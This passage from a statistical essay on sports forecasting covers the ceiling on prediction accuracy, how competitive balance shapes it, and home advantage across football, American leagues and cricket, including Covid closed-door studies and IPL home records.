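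Some published values are also puzzling. Aoki and colleagues give the NBA a φ above 0.95 in every season, but the same calculation from earlier NBA records gives about 0.86. Teams may have become less equal since then, but a φ of 0.95 over 82 games would require the spread of winning percentages to be more than 50% wider than in those earlier records.

Uneven fixtures also affect the coefficient. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, make the same criticism of a closely related measure, the variance from luck divided by the observed variance. Aoki and colleagues reduced the problem by using only leagues in which every team plays every other at least twice, which excludes the IPL.

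### Working backwards from betting odds

Lopez and colleagues used betting odds from the four big North American leagues instead of win totals. The odds on a match carry more information about the teams than the result does.

The model is a Bradley–Terry model with home advantage and an error term for each match, fitted to betting odds instead of results. It is also a state-space model, which means it treats each team's strength as a hidden quantity that can change each week. Between seasons, strength tends to move back towards the league average. An ice hockey team keeps about 54% of its lead or deficit relative to that average from one season to the next, and an American football team keeps about 69%.

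Team strength is measured on the log-odds scale, where a team with a strength of 1 has a 73% chance of beating an average team at a neutral ground. The standard deviation of strength was 0.18 in baseball, 0.25 in ice hockey, 0.56 in American football and 0.66 in basketball. Strength therefore varied more than three times as much among NBA teams as among baseball teams.

To compare the leagues fairly, Lopez and colleagues drew two teams at random from a random week, calculated the better team's chance of winning at a neutral ground, and repeated this 1,000 times for each league. The better team rarely had at least a 75% chance of winning in baseball or ice hockey, but it had more than a 75% chance in 20% of American football match-ups and 27% of basketball match-ups.

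They also calculated a parity index, which is 1 if every match is a coin flip and 0 if every result is certain. Half of the index is roughly the weaker side's average chance of winning, which makes it possible to compare their results with the upset frequencies:

| League | Upset frequency, Ben-Naim and colleagues | Weaker side's average chance, from Lopez and colleagues | Stronger side's median chance, from Lopez and colleagues |
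|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 44.1% | 43.5% | 56% |
| Ice hockey | 41.4% | 42% | 57% |
| American football | 36.4% | 35% | 64% |
| Basketball | 36.5% | 33% | 67% |

The figures are surprisingly close, given that one set comes from up to a century of results and the other from about ten years of odds. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since the leagues changed over that time and the upset counts include matches in which the better side had the worse record. Aoki and colleagues provide a third estimate for basketball. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model to the points scored in five NBA seasons, using information such as players' salaries to estimate each team's skill, and found that the less skilled team won 36% of games.

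The betting-odds method therefore looks like the best of the three for single matches. It allows for the strength of the opposition, separates out home advantage and doesn't depend on the season's length. Its main assumption is that the odds are the true probabilities. Lopez and colleagues justify this by showing that the odds are well calibrated, but odds can be well calibrated without being the true probabilities.

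If a side has a 70% chance of winning when its best bowler plays and a 40% chance when he doesn't, and he plays in half of its matches, a forecaster who never knows whether he is playing can say 55% every time and be perfectly calibrated. This forecaster always picks the side and is right 55% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.248. A second forecaster, who does know, says 70% when the bowler plays and 40% when he doesn't. This forecaster picks the side in the first case and its opponents in the second, and is right 65% of the time, with a score of 0.225. Both forecasters are calibrated, but part of what looks like chance to the first is information the second has.

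Lopez and colleagues also used their model to forecast games from earlier odds only. Its Brier scores matched those of the actual odds in basketball (0.194) and American football (0.226), but were worse in baseball (0.245 against 0.241). They attribute the difference to the starting pitcher, who changes from game to game and was not included in the model.

### The college basketball ceiling

The point at which forecasters stop improving gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling on accuracy. *Predicting NCAAB match outcomes using ML techniques* (Shi, Moorthy and Zimmermann, 2013) used this approach for American college basketball, whose top division has more than 300 teams playing about 30 games each per season. The researchers trained five kinds of machine-learning model on past seasons and tested them on each season from 2009 to 2013, with more than 5,300 games in every test.

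The most useful inputs were the location of the game and the points each team scored and allowed per 100 possessions, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. The best models were a neural network and naive Bayes, a much simpler method that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. Both were right in roughly 70 to 73% of games. More training data didn't help, and neither did giving the models the differences between the two teams' statistics.

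The best existing rating systems did slightly better, at 74 to 75%, and the worst got 62 to 64%, about the same as always picking the home side. Shi and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be a "glass ceiling" at 74 to 75%.

They found support for this in other sports, where the best results they cite include 74.3% for the NBA, 76.9% for football and 78.6% for American football. These figures are weak evidence of a shared limit because sports differ a lot in how often upsets happen. Even closing odds predict only about 55% of results in Serie A. The American football figure also matches the result of the early 14-match test in Bunker and Susnjak's review.

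The evidence is better for college basketball itself, because very different methods reached similar accuracies on thousands of games. Shi and colleagues offer two explanations. The statistics might leave out things that matter, such as experience and leadership, or a large share of games might be truly unpredictable.

Their results cannot show which explanation is right. If all the models use similar statistics, they should level off at a similar accuracy under either one. A better test would be to add a new kind of information, such as late injury news, and see whether accuracy rises. A rise would mean that the data had limited the earlier models. If accuracy stays the same, the sport itself may set the limit, but some other missing information could still improve the forecasts.

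Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that any claim that something is unpredictable depends on the information available, and that researchers can never be sure they have measured everything relevant. What looks like chance today may be predictable with better data.

The accuracy of sports forecasts must still have a limit below 100%, because some decisive events happen only after play starts. *Match predictions in soccer* (2024) gives red cards and injuries during the match as examples. A forecaster can estimate how likely they are, but cannot know beforehand that a defender will be sent off after 20 minutes. The paper also mentions missing players and match tactics. Their effects are hard to measure, but at least some of the information exists before the match, so better data could reduce the uncertainty.

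A forecaster's success is therefore better evidence about the best possible accuracy than a failure to improve. If a rating system keeps getting 74% of college basketball games right, the best possible accuracy for those games is at least about 74%. Even if other systems do no better, 80% may still be possible.

### Why even leagues are harder to predict

The maximum accuracy of forecasts is probably higher in college basketball than in professional leagues because college teams are so unequal. Some have far more money and exposure than others, and attract much better players. In an evenly matched league, each team's true chance of winning is usually close to 50%, so even the best pick is often wrong.

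It is also harder to tell which side is better when the gap is small, but choosing a side with a 49% chance over one with 51% lowers accuracy in such matches by only two percentage points. The main problem is that even always choosing the better side would give little more accuracy than guessing.

*Environmental structure and competitive scoring advantages in team competitions* (2013) tested the effect of matching teams by skill. It used a measure of balance on which higher values mean scoring is closer to a series of fair coin flips. Competitions between teams of roughly equal skill had a balance of 45.9, compared with 20.9 for competitions with no control for skill. Across 125 types of competition, those with more balanced outcomes were less predictable.

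The amount of luck in a game depends on who is playing as well as on the rules. Gilbert and Wells point out that a game will seem to involve more luck if its players are about equally skilled. Chess between two equally strong grandmasters is hard to predict, but a grandmaster will almost always beat a beginner. Likewise, the frequency of upsets in the NBA or the IPL could be quite different from that in basketball or T20 cricket elsewhere.

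Leagues can make their teams more evenly matched. Ben-Naim and colleagues suggest that American football did so by sharing revenue, giving stronger teams harder fixtures and using a draft that gives weak teams early picks of new players. The IPL gives every team the same auction budget, which should have a similar effect.

The rules still matter, mainly because they affect the number of chances to score. Aoki and colleagues note that football has only about 2.6 goals a match, so one lucky goal can decide the result, while in basketball and volleyball luck has more chances to even out. A side with a 52% chance of getting each score would win 53% of matches with three scores and about 66% of matches with 101.

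In cricket, the same reasoning suggests that a T20 match should leave more to chance than a longer match between the same two sides. A Test gives the better side far more overs to show its superiority, although it may also end in a draw.

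## How large is home advantage, and what produces it?

A team's home record depends on how good the team is as well as on how much it gains from playing at home. Suppose a side wins 70% of its home matches and 60% of its away matches, with no draws. It wins most of its home matches mainly because it is a good side. Against average opponents, the Bradley–Terry model puts its log-odds of winning at b + h at home and b − h away. Subtracting one from the other removes the side's strength, b, and leaves twice its home advantage, h, so

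h = [ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) − ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4)] ÷ 2 = 0.22

At home against an equally good side, this team would have a 55.5% chance of winning.

One season gives only a rough estimate of a single club's home advantage. A club in a 20-team football league plays 19 home matches, so a 70% home record has a standard error of more than ten percentage points. Researchers therefore usually estimate one home advantage for a whole league.

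### Balanced and unbalanced schedules

If every team plays every other team once at home and once away, strong sides are at home exactly as often as weak ones, and differences in strength cancel out across the league. Researchers can then count home wins, average the home sides' lead in goals, or calculate

home share of points = points won by home sides ÷ points won by all sides

where 50% means no home advantage. The choice of measure matters a little. Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *How does spectator presence affect football?*, note that very dominant or very weak teams can lower home advantage in points, presumably because their results depend less on where they play.

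Many schedules are unbalanced. In American football, for instance, better teams are more likely to play at home in some competitions, so a simple count of home wins credits the ground with part of the hosts' strength. The remedy is to estimate both at once. Benz, Bliss and Lopez (2024), in *A comprehensive survey of the home advantage in American football*, used

expected winning margin = home side's strength − away side's strength + h

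where h is in points. The earlier estimates they collected for the NFL include 3.2 points for 1998–2003 and 2.4 for 2006–14.

Lopez and colleagues used betting odds to make the same kind of correction. They estimated that a home side's chance of beating an equal opponent is 54.0% in baseball, 55.5% in ice hockey, 58.9% in American football and 62.0% in basketball. The football and basketball figures are two to three percentage points above the actual home win rates, mostly because the odds slightly overstated home sides' chances.

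### Possible causes

The crowd may lift the home players or sway the referee. Visitors may be tired from the journey, the home side knows the ground, and teams may choose bolder tactics at home. These factors all occur together in an ordinary match, so the most useful evidence comes from matches where one is missing.

Wunderlich and colleagues cite evidence that home advantage falls at first when a team moves to a new stadium in the same city. The team keeps its supporters and its opponents travel about as far as before, so the fall suggests that familiarity with the ground matters. Altitude may work in a similar way. Lopez and colleagues found that Denver, which is unusually high, had the largest home advantage in baseball, basketball and American football, and the seventh largest in ice hockey. Its basketball team had a 66.1% chance of beating an equal side at home, worth about 1.7 more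 wins a season than an average home advantage. That figure could overstate the advantage if visiting teams tended to rest their stars in Denver.

Travel seems to have a modest effect. Benz and colleagues cite a study in which NFL home teams did better against visitors who had travelled further, but not by enough for gamblers to profit. Home advantage also exists in Kreisliga A, a low amateur division in Germany where teams travel short distances and play in front of almost nobody. Wunderlich and colleagues found that home sides there earned 0.36 more points per match than visitors over 5,624 matches, about the same as in professional football without spectators (0.32). Amateur pitches differ more in size and surface than professional ones, so familiarity with the pitch may matter more in amateur football.

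One experiment suggests that referees use crowd noise to judge how serious a foul is. In the NFL, home teams recovered fewer fumbles (dropped balls) after the league introduced instant replay, which suggests that officials had been favoring them on close calls. Tactics are the hardest cause to isolate. Teams attack more at home, but they may do so because they already expect to win.

### Matches without spectators

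The Covid pandemic provided a much larger test. Most football leagues stopped in March 2020, and many finished the season in empty stadiums that summer. Visiting teams still had to travel and play on an unfamiliar ground, so any fall in home advantage should mainly reflect the missing crowd, if little else changed.

*Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021) compared matches before and after the Covid-19 break in the 2019–20 season, in 23 leagues across 17 countries. Wunderlich and colleagues studied ten European leagues over ten seasons. *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Benz and Lopez, 2020) modelled 17 European leagues separately and allowed for each team's attacking and defensive strength.

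*A complete season with attendance restrictions confirms the relevant contribution of spectators* (Sors, Grassi and colleagues, 2022) covers the whole following season in the top two divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. About 91% of those matches had no spectators, and the rest had small crowds. This is the only one of the four studies with a balanced schedule.

| Study | Matches under restrictions | Earlier matches | Home results, before and after | Yellow cards |
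|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson and colleagues | 1,498 | 4,983 | Home wins 43.8%, then 41.2% | Gap moved against home sides by a third of a card |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 1,006 | 36,882 | Goal lead 0.33, then 0.22 | Home sides went from 0.30 fewer than visitors to 0.15 more |
| Benz and Lopez | 1,699 | 25,158 | Goal lead 0.32, then 0.24 | Home sides' edge shrank in 15 of 17 leagues |
| Sors and colleagues | 3,898 | 19,817 | Home wins 44.7%, then 40.8% | No significant difference without crowds |

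Home advantage fell in all four, but it did not disappear. Two studies reach different conclusions, but both are compatible with a true fall of three or four percentage points in home wins. Bryson and colleagues report no significant effect on results once they allow for the teams and referees, but the raw drop in home wins in their study has a 95% interval from about zero to 5.4 points. Sors and colleagues report a clear fall, with an interval from 2.1 to 5.5 points.

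### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes only from the choice of measure. The home win rate fell by 3.8 percentage points, which sounds small. In the same matches, the home share of points fell from 59.4% to 55.0%, so home sides lost nearly half of their lead over an even split.

The comparison period matters more. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate that the home sides' goal lead shrank by 33% when they use all ten seasons, but by only 18% when they compare matches within 2019–20. Home sides had already been doing worse than usual that season before the stadiums closed. This was probably luck, because the home advantage implied by betting odds stayed fairly steady until the restart and then dropped sharply. If so, the within-season comparison understates the crowd's effect. A long-term decline in home advantage could make studies that use older seasons overstate it, but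 cannot explain most of the fall that Sors and colleagues found, because the home sides' lead in points still shrank by about 44% when measured against 2018–19 alone.

Another difficulty is that the matches left over in summer 2020 were not a balanced set, so stronger teams could by chance have been at home or away more often. *Home advantage of European major football leagues under COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) dealt with this by rating teams over short periods of about five rounds and still found a smaller home advantage behind closed doors.

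Statistical choices also affect the findings. Bryson and colleagues included crowd size as a separate term, so their closed-doors estimate captures only the extra effect of an empty stadium, beyond that of a smaller crowd. Wunderlich and colleagues criticise another study for counting every match twice, once for each team, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

Benz and Lopez blame linear regression. In their simulations, its estimates of home advantage were off by 0.4 to 0.5 goals, while their own model's were off by about 0.06. But the test was harsh on linear regression because the version they used gave each team separate home and away terms, so it in effect estimated home advantage for a single reference team. A simpler linear model with one strength per team did almost as well as their own model.

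Luck affects findings about single leagues the most. Benz and Lopez found that home advantage fell in 11 leagues and rose in six, and suggest that the break affected countries differently. Restart dates and training conditions varied, and leagues began to allow five substitutions instead of three. But most of the leagues played only 60 to 130 matches after the restart, and a home win rate measured over 82 matches has a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way. In England's top division, home advantage appeared to rise slightly in the summer of 2020. The next season, again mostly without crowds, home sides won 37.9% of matches, the lowest share in the division's history according to FootballRates' *Lowest Home Win Pct (Top Flight)*.

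In the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, home teams' share of points fell from 54.4% to 44.1% in the 83 matches without a crowd, according to Tilp and Thaller's *Covid-19 Has Turned Home Advantage Into Home Disadvantage* (2020). *During and after COVID-19* (2024) confirms the fall but shows that home advantage was almost back to its 2018–19 level in 2020–21, when most stadiums were still empty. It concludes that teams had got used to playing without crowds. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since Bryson and colleagues found no sign that teams adjusted as they played more matches without fans, and home advantage stayed low across the ten leagues that Sors and colleagues studied.

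### Did the referees cause it?

Yellow cards changed more consistently than results did. Referees showed more cards to visiting teams when there was a crowd, but the gap closed or slightly reversed when there wasn't. Players may have behaved differently too, but less biased refereeing is the simplest explanation, especially given the experiment with crowd noise.

It is much less clear that those cards decide matches. In Portugal's top division and Germany's second, Benz and Lopez found at least a 98% probability that home sides' advantage in cards had shrunk, yet their advantage in goals rose slightly. In Wunderlich and colleagues' data, home sides' lead in shots also fell by more than half, considerably more than their lead in goals. One possible reason is that a noisy crowd encourages home players to take poor shots.

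Crowds therefore probably account for between a fifth and a half of home advantage in European football, by influencing the referee, the players or both. The rest must come from factors that remain in an empty stadium, such as familiarity, travel, tactics and expectations, but these studies cannot separate their effects.

### American football and basketball in 2020

In the 2020 NFL regular season, when most stadiums were empty or nearly empty, home teams won 127 games, lost 128 and tied one. According to FOX6 News' *No place like home?*, it was the first season since the 1970 merger of the two professional leagues in which visitors won more games than home teams. Home teams had won 57.5% of games over the previous 50 seasons.

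The 2020 NFL season is limited evidence for a crowd effect because one season is a small sample. The 95% interval for that year's home win rate runs from about 44% to 56%, which excludes the 50-year average but comfortably includes the 51.8% of 2019, when the stadiums were full. Three of San Francisco's "home" games were also played at a neutral ground, and without them the home teams' record was 127–125–1 (NFL, 2021).

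The betting market gives a steadier measure of home advantage. The NFL's analysis estimates that the market valued playing at home at 3.3 points in 2006 and 1.3 in 2020. The value fell slowly for years and then dropped by more than a point in 2020, so the empty stadiums probably sped up an existing decline.

*The Influence of Home-Court Advantage in Elite Basketball*, a review, describes a study of ten European leagues in which the home side's chance of winning fell by 5.1% in games without spectators. The fall persisted after spectators returned, so something else must have contributed, which weakens the evidence that crowds produce home advantage.

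### The long decline

In England's top division, home sides won 65% of matches in 1895 but only about 42% in 2025–26 as of late February, according to Sky Sports' *Home advantage is on the wane in the Premier League*. The fall over the whole period is unmistakable. It is much harder to see in recent seasons:

| Season, England's top division | Home wins |
|---|---|
| Average since 1992–93 | 45.7% |
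| 2020–21 (mostly without crowds) | 37.9% |
| 2021–22 | 42.9% |
| 2022–23 | 48.4% |
| 2024–25 | 40.8% |
| 2025–26 (first 329 of 380 matches) | 41.6% |

The BBC's *Crumbling fortresses*, which gives the long-run average, reports no trend before the low figure for 2024–25. Luck alone can easily move a single season of 380 matches five percentage points from the average. The two latest seasons together are low enough to suggest a real dip in the top division, but FootballRates shows no similar dip across all English league football. Home sides in its data won 43.1% of matches in 2024–25 and the same share of the first 1,890 in 2025–26, slightly more than in any season from 2012–13 to 2015–16.

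Differences between levels of American football may help explain the decline in home advantage. Benz and colleagues analysed games from 2004 to 2023, excluding 2020, and found that home advantage had probably fallen in the NFL and the higher levels of college football. In high schools, where they had almost 1.3 million games, it was flat or perhaps rising in nearly every state. They suggest that easier travel and instant replay have helped visiting teams at the higher levels. This explanation fits the pattern, but the comparison does not test either factor directly.

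### What this does to a model trained on older seasons

A model trained on older seasons will overestimate home sides' chances if home advantage has since fallen. In a sport without draws, overstating every home side's chance by d adds d² to the expected Brier score. If a model gave NFL home sides the old average of 57.5% in a season when their true average was 50%, its expected score would be worse by 0.075² = 0.0056. The NFL betting odds in Lopez and colleagues' data improved on a constant 50% forecast by only 0.024, so the outdated home advantage would cancel almost a quarter of that improvement.

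Ordinary drift in home advantage harms forecasts far less. An error of three percentage points adds only 0.0009 to the average squared error, and it changes the predicted winner only in close matches. It matters more to a gambler, because three points is more than the typical bookmaker's margin in those North American leagues (about 2%). A model that overestimated home sides' chances by that much would keep recommending bets on them that were not worth taking.

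Bookmakers made a similar mistake, according to *Bookmakers' mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga* (2020). Benz and Lopez also cite research in which betting on Bundesliga away teams after the restart was profitable. The NFL betting market also seems to have taken time to adjust, pricing home advantage at 1.8 points in the first seven weeks of the 2020 season and 0.9 points in the next seven.

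A single season's home win rate is too noisy for forecasters to rely on the latest season alone. Benz and colleagues compared three versions of their model in 55 competitions, counting each state's high schools as one. A constant home advantage gave the best predictions in 29 competitions and a steady trend in 22, while a separate value for each season was rarely best. Forecasters will usually do better if they let home advantage change slowly and make larger adjustments only for known disruptions, such as a closed stadium.

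## Do the ground and local conditions decide cricket matches?

Familiarity with the ground should matter more in cricket than in most sports, because the grounds differ more. Every NBA court is the same size, but the boundary is further away at some cricket grounds than at others. Pitches also vary in soil, grass and moisture, which changes how fast the ball comes off them, how high it bounces and how much it turns.

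Players who are used to one kind of pitch often struggle on another. ESPNcricinfo's *Bad tourists* describes an Australian side whose batters failed in England against seam bowling (fast bowling in which the ball changes direction on landing) and in Asia against spin. England had won four home Test series in a row against Australia but had also lost 5–0 in Australia.

In Test cricket the home country also prepares the pitch. Wisden's *CSK have the best home record in the IPL* notes that India usually produces pitches that help spin, because it has more good spin bowlers than most of its opponents.

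Preparing a pitch to suit the home team doesn't always work. *Home team advantage in international cricket* (Kumar, Malik and Balasubramanian, 2026) describes two recent disputes over pitches. One concerned the 2023 World Cup final, which India hosted and lost. The other followed a Test in South Africa that ended within two days in January 2024. Critics accused South Africa of preparing the pitch for its own bowlers, but India won.

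### Home records by format

Kumar and colleagues collected results from men's internationals played between 2019 and 2024 for which the ICC had published a pitch rating. Morley and Thomas (2005), in *An investigation of home advantage and other factors affecting outcomes*, studied the English counties' one-day league in 1996 and 1997, when each side batted for up to 40 overs.

| Competition | Period | Decided matches | Home wins | 95% interval |
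|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 2019–24 | 152 | 64% | 56–71% |
| ODIs | 2019–24 | 273 | 65% | 59–70% |
| T20 internationals | 2019–24 | 215 | 55% | 48–62% |
| English one-day league | 1996–97 | 270 | 57% | 51–63% |

The Test and ODI figures are higher than the NBA's 59.5%. The hosts' strength doesn't seem to explain these figures, since the home side ranked higher in about half of the ODIs and only 42% of the Tests. The English league schedule was balanced because the 1997 fixtures reversed those of 1996.

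Over the whole history of Test cricket, home sides have won 1.6 times as often as visitors, according to Sportskeeda's *Winning away in Test cricket*. That is 62% of decided matches, close to the figure for 2019–24. But nearly a third of all Tests have been drawn, compared with 15% in the recent period. Always picking the home side would therefore have been right just over 40% of the time historically and 54% of the time in 2019–24.

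Playing at home seems to be worth less in T20 internationals than in ODIs. The difference is about ten percentage points, a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. This fits the idea that a shorter match leaves more to chance.

A single ground's record is a poor guide to home advantage, because it depends heavily on which team plays there. Howstat's *Home / Away Side Win Percentage for Grounds* shows that home sides won 55% of 83 Tests in Adelaide and lost 22%. At the AMI Stadium in Christchurch, they won 20% of 40 Tests and lost 40%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Australia has usually had a better Test team than New Zealand.

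Kumar and colleagues also tested whether results depended on the quality of the pitch, as rated by the match referee. They report several significant effects, but the T20 ones cannot be right. Only 13 of the T20 matches had a pitch rated "average", the grade with which they compared the others. On the log-odds scale, any comparison with 13 matches has a standard error of at least

√(1 ÷ (13 × 0.25)) = 0.55

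and they report about 0.05. Forecasters couldn't use these ratings in any case, because the referee gives them after the match.

### What produced the counties' advantage?

Morley and Thomas found that neither attendance nor the share of home members in the crowd made a significant difference to home advantage in the English league, though crowds averaged fewer than 3,000. Home sides also did about as well against neighbouring counties as against those that had to travel further.

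They expected home sides to do especially well at grounds the county used only once or twice in the two seasons, because visitors would know those grounds least. Home sides did slightly worse there, perhaps because they didn't know the grounds well either, but the difference was small enough to be luck. With only 270 matches, the study could have missed quite large effects.

The simplest models used the toss, whether the ground was rarely used and whether rain had shortened the match. They got 53–54% of results right, worse than the 57% from always picking the home side. Adding the teams' form and how much the match mattered to each side's chances of winning the title raised accuracy to 62–63%.

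Even that improvement is overstated, because Morley and Thomas measured accuracy on the same matches they used to fit the models. Their measure of importance also introduces a form of data leakage, because it depends on the champions' final points total, which nobody knows until the season ends.

### Do some countries gain more than others?

McEwan, Pote and colleagues (2023), in *The role of selected pre-match covariates on the outcome of One-day International*, analysed 1,228 ODIs involving eight leading countries from 2007 to 2017. They excluded matches at neutral grounds and matches with rain-adjusted targets. For each country, they fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much playing at home, winning the toss, batting first and playing partly at night each changed the log-odds of winning.

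The result for playing at home is an odds ratio, the odds of winning at home divided by the odds of winning away, where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). If a team gains as much at home as it loses away, the logarithm of this ratio is 2h, and its chance of beating an equal side at home is

√(odds ratio) ÷ (1 + √(odds ratio))

| Country | Odds ratio | Chance of beating an equal side at home |
|---|---|---|
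| New Zealand | 3.31 | 65% |
| Australia | 2.85 | 63% |
| India | 2.11 | 59% |
| West Indies | 1.92 | 58% |
| England | 1.66 | 56% |
| Sri Lanka | 1.66 | 56% |
| South Africa | 1.50 | 55% |
| Pakistan | 1.34 | 54% |

The home effect was statistically significant only for New Zealand, Australia and India. McEwan and colleagues conclude that each country has its own pattern and suggest that South Africa and Pakistan might make good neutral hosts for tournaments.

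The data don't support that conclusion. An effect can be significant in one country and not in another even if it is the same size in both. A standard test of whether the eight estimates differ gives a value of 5.3, and luck alone would give about 7. The results are therefore compatible with a single home advantage for every country, worth about 58% against an equal opponent. (Most of Pakistan's "home" matches were in the United Arab Emirates, so a smaller advantage there would be no surprise.)

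Smaller samples give less precise estimates. McEwan and colleagues used 28 matches between New Zealand and Australia to estimate that New Zealand's odds of winning are 36 times higher at home than away, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 550.

The models were also poor at telling wins from losses. If we paired each team's wins with its losses at random, the model for New Zealand, the best of the eight, would give the win a higher probability than the loss in 69% of pairs. For South Africa, Sri Lanka and Pakistan the figure was 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. None of the models included the strength of the opposition, which probably matters more than any of the four factors they did include.

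### The IPL's home record

By early April 2025, home sides had won 494 of 943 IPL matches, according to Wisden (2025). That is 53% of the matches with a winner, but the count includes seasons played abroad and pandemic seasons in which several teams shared a few grounds. Wisden therefore made a second count, limited to league matches at grounds that were home to only one team that season.

| IPL matches | Home wins | Away wins | Home share | 95% interval |
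|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, to early April 2025 | 494 | 434 | 53% | 50–56% |
| At the home side's own ground | 425 | 360 | 54% | 51–58% |
| The remainder | 69 | 74 | 48% | 40–56% |
| 2026 league stage | 36 | 33 | 52% | 40–64% |

The remainder is roughly what we would expect if "home" were only a label in those matches. At real home grounds the advantage is small but probably not zero. Sportskeeda's *Unfair home advantage* counted 345 home wins from 2008 to 2023, about 21% more than away wins, so 55% of the wins went to the home team.

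The 2024 season began with nine home wins in a row, which started a public debate about home advantage. In 2025, home and away sides each won seven of the first 14 matches. If home sides win 54% of matches, about one 70-match season in nine will include a run of nine home wins.

One reason the effect is so small is that IPL teams aren't local in the way national teams are. They buy players from the same pool at auction, so a visiting team can have good spin bowlers too, and sometimes has more local players than the hosts. The matches are also short. Wisden's article on Chennai puts home advantage about 14% lower in non-international T20 matches than in T20 internationals. Both are the same length, so the mixing of squads probably matters as well as the length of the match.

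IPL teams also have little control over their pitches because league rules prevent them from influencing how ground staff prepare the surface. In the first two weeks of the 2025 season, at least four teams expressed concern about their home pitches. Visit in Rajasthan's *From Chepauk to Eden Gardens* reports that Chennai's coach, Stephen Fleming, said after a home defeat in March 2025 that there was no home advantage at the team's ground.

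### Testing home ground and toss team by team

*Do Home Ground and Toss Win Make Cricket An Unfair Game?* (Nagpal, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) examined the league's first fifteen seasons, from 2008 to 2022. It ran two chi-square tests for each of 14 team names, one for home ground and one for the toss. Delhi appears twice because it changed its name. The home-ground tests excluded matches played outside India. A chi-square test compares the observed numbers of wins and losses with those expected if the factor made no difference, and a larger statistic means a bigger mismatch.

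Nagpal and colleagues found a significant link between home ground and winning for Chennai, Kolkata, Rajasthan and Hyderabad. They found a significant link between the toss and winning only for Gujarat Lions, a team that lasted two seasons. Their lenient threshold gives a false alarm 10% of the time, so the single toss result is no more than luck alone should produce, which is one or two significant results in every 14 tests.

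Adding up the 14 statistics makes better use of the data. If a factor had no effect on any team, the total should be about 14. It is 15 for the toss and 33 for home ground. This comparison is approximate because each match counts twice, once for each team. Home ground therefore seems to matter in the IPL, though the effect is too small to detect reliably in most teams' records.

Nagpal and colleagues then built models for Mumbai, Chennai and Bengaluru that classified 82% to 89% of results correctly. Besides home ground and the toss, the models use "batting performance", which compares the two sides' scoring rates and runs per wicket in the same match. Those figures nearly determine the result and aren't known until the match is played, so the models don't forecast results in advance.

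This input also makes the models' home effect hard to interpret, because the models compare home and away matches in which the team batted equally well relative to its opponents. A familiar pitch may help a team mainly by helping it bat better. The model for Mumbai, for example, has a large home effect, even though the simpler test found almost no link between where Mumbai played and whether it won.

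### Is Chennai's home record as good as it looks?

Chennai Super Kings are the team best known for winning at home. The pitch at their ground, Chepauk, is slow, and they have built squads to suit it. Chennai won six of their eight home matches in 2019. Spinners bowled 56% of Chennai's overs in those matches and 46% of their opponents'. The club's chief executive said that season the target was to win five of every seven home matches.

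From 2008 to 2023, Chennai won 45 of 64 home matches, or 70%, according to Sportskeeda. The standard error is

√(0.703 × 0.297 ÷ 64) = 0.057, and 1.96 × 0.057 = 0.112

so the 95% interval runs from 59% to 82%. That excludes the league's 54%, but 70% is probably too high as a forecast, because it is the best home record of 15 teams and so is likely to owe something to luck.

Statisticians correct for this with shrinkage, which moves an extreme record towards the average. One simple version adds k imaginary matches with average results:

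estimate = (wins + k × m) ÷ (matches + k)

where m is the league's average home win rate. The value of k depends on how much teams really differ. If they are all much the same, an unusual record is mostly luck and k should be large. Write τ for the standard deviation of the teams' true home win rates. Then

k = m(1 − m) ÷ τ² − 1

The 15 home records in Wisden's table are more spread out than luck alone would make them, and the excess implies a τ of about nine percentage points. That gives

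k = 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 0.09² − 1 ≈ 30

Chennai's estimate is therefore (45 + 30 × 0.54) ÷ (64 + 30) = 65%.

The correction is much bigger for short records. In 2008 Rajasthan won all seven of their home matches and Deccan Chargers lost all seven of theirs. The same formula gives 63% for Rajasthan and 44% for Deccan. Deccan won the title the following year, when the league moved to South Africa and no team had a home ground.

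We also need Chennai's record at other grounds to separate the effect of their home ground from the general quality of the team. Up to early April 2025, they had 55 wins and 23 defeats at home, and 62 wins and 63 defeats elsewhere, including at neutral grounds, according to Wisden. Their win rate was 21 percentage points higher at home, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 34 points. Away from home they were only two points better than the average team, so most of their unusual success at home seems to depend on the ground and the squad they built for it.

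Luck probably inflates Chennai's 21-point gap too. Among the eight teams with more than 60 home matches, the gap averages about 10 points and ranges from minus 2 for Punjab to 21 for Chennai. Even if all eight teams benefited equally from playing at home, luck would produce at least that much variation about one time in nine. Adjusting for luck reduces the estimate of Chennai's gap to about 14 points.

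These estimates depend on what counts as a home match. Visit in Rajasthan gives Chennai 72 home wins from 113 matches, or 64%, presumably because it includes neutral grounds. Sportskeeda's article is inconsistent, since it also gives Chennai 47 home wins over the same period. In 2026 Chennai won four of their seven home matches and two of their seven away, which fits a home advantage but is far too little evidence to confirm one.

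### How much can the venue add to a model?

Many cricket models include the name of the ground. Because both teams play there, the name helps predict the winner only in combination with something else, such as which team is at home, how much each relies on spin or, if dew is likely, which side bats second.

Knowing which side is at home improves the Brier score very little in the IPL. Forecasting the true home win rate, w, for every match instead of 50% improves the score by (w − 0.5)², which is only 0.0016 when w is 54%. In ODIs, where estimates of w range from 58% to 65%, the improvement is 0.0064 to 0.0225, or 4 to 14 times as large.

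Including the venue improves accuracy just as little once a model accounts for team strength. Suppose one side's chance of winning at a neutral ground varies evenly between 30% and 70%, and playing at home adds four percentage points. A forecaster who knows the teams' strengths but ignores the venue is right 60.0% of the time, and one who includes it, 60.4%. They pick different winners in only one match in ten. Detecting the difference from accuracy alone, with the usual 80% power, would take about 49,000 matches, or more than 600 IPL seasons.

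Estimating a separate home advantage for each team could improve forecasts a little more, particularly for Chennai. But seven home matches a season make only 35 in five years, so a team's home win rate has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. If a model estimates each team's record at each ground without shrinking it toward an average, the estimates will reflect a lot of luck. In the IPL, one modest home advantage for the whole league and a slightly larger one for Chennai would capture most of what the venue can add to a forecast.

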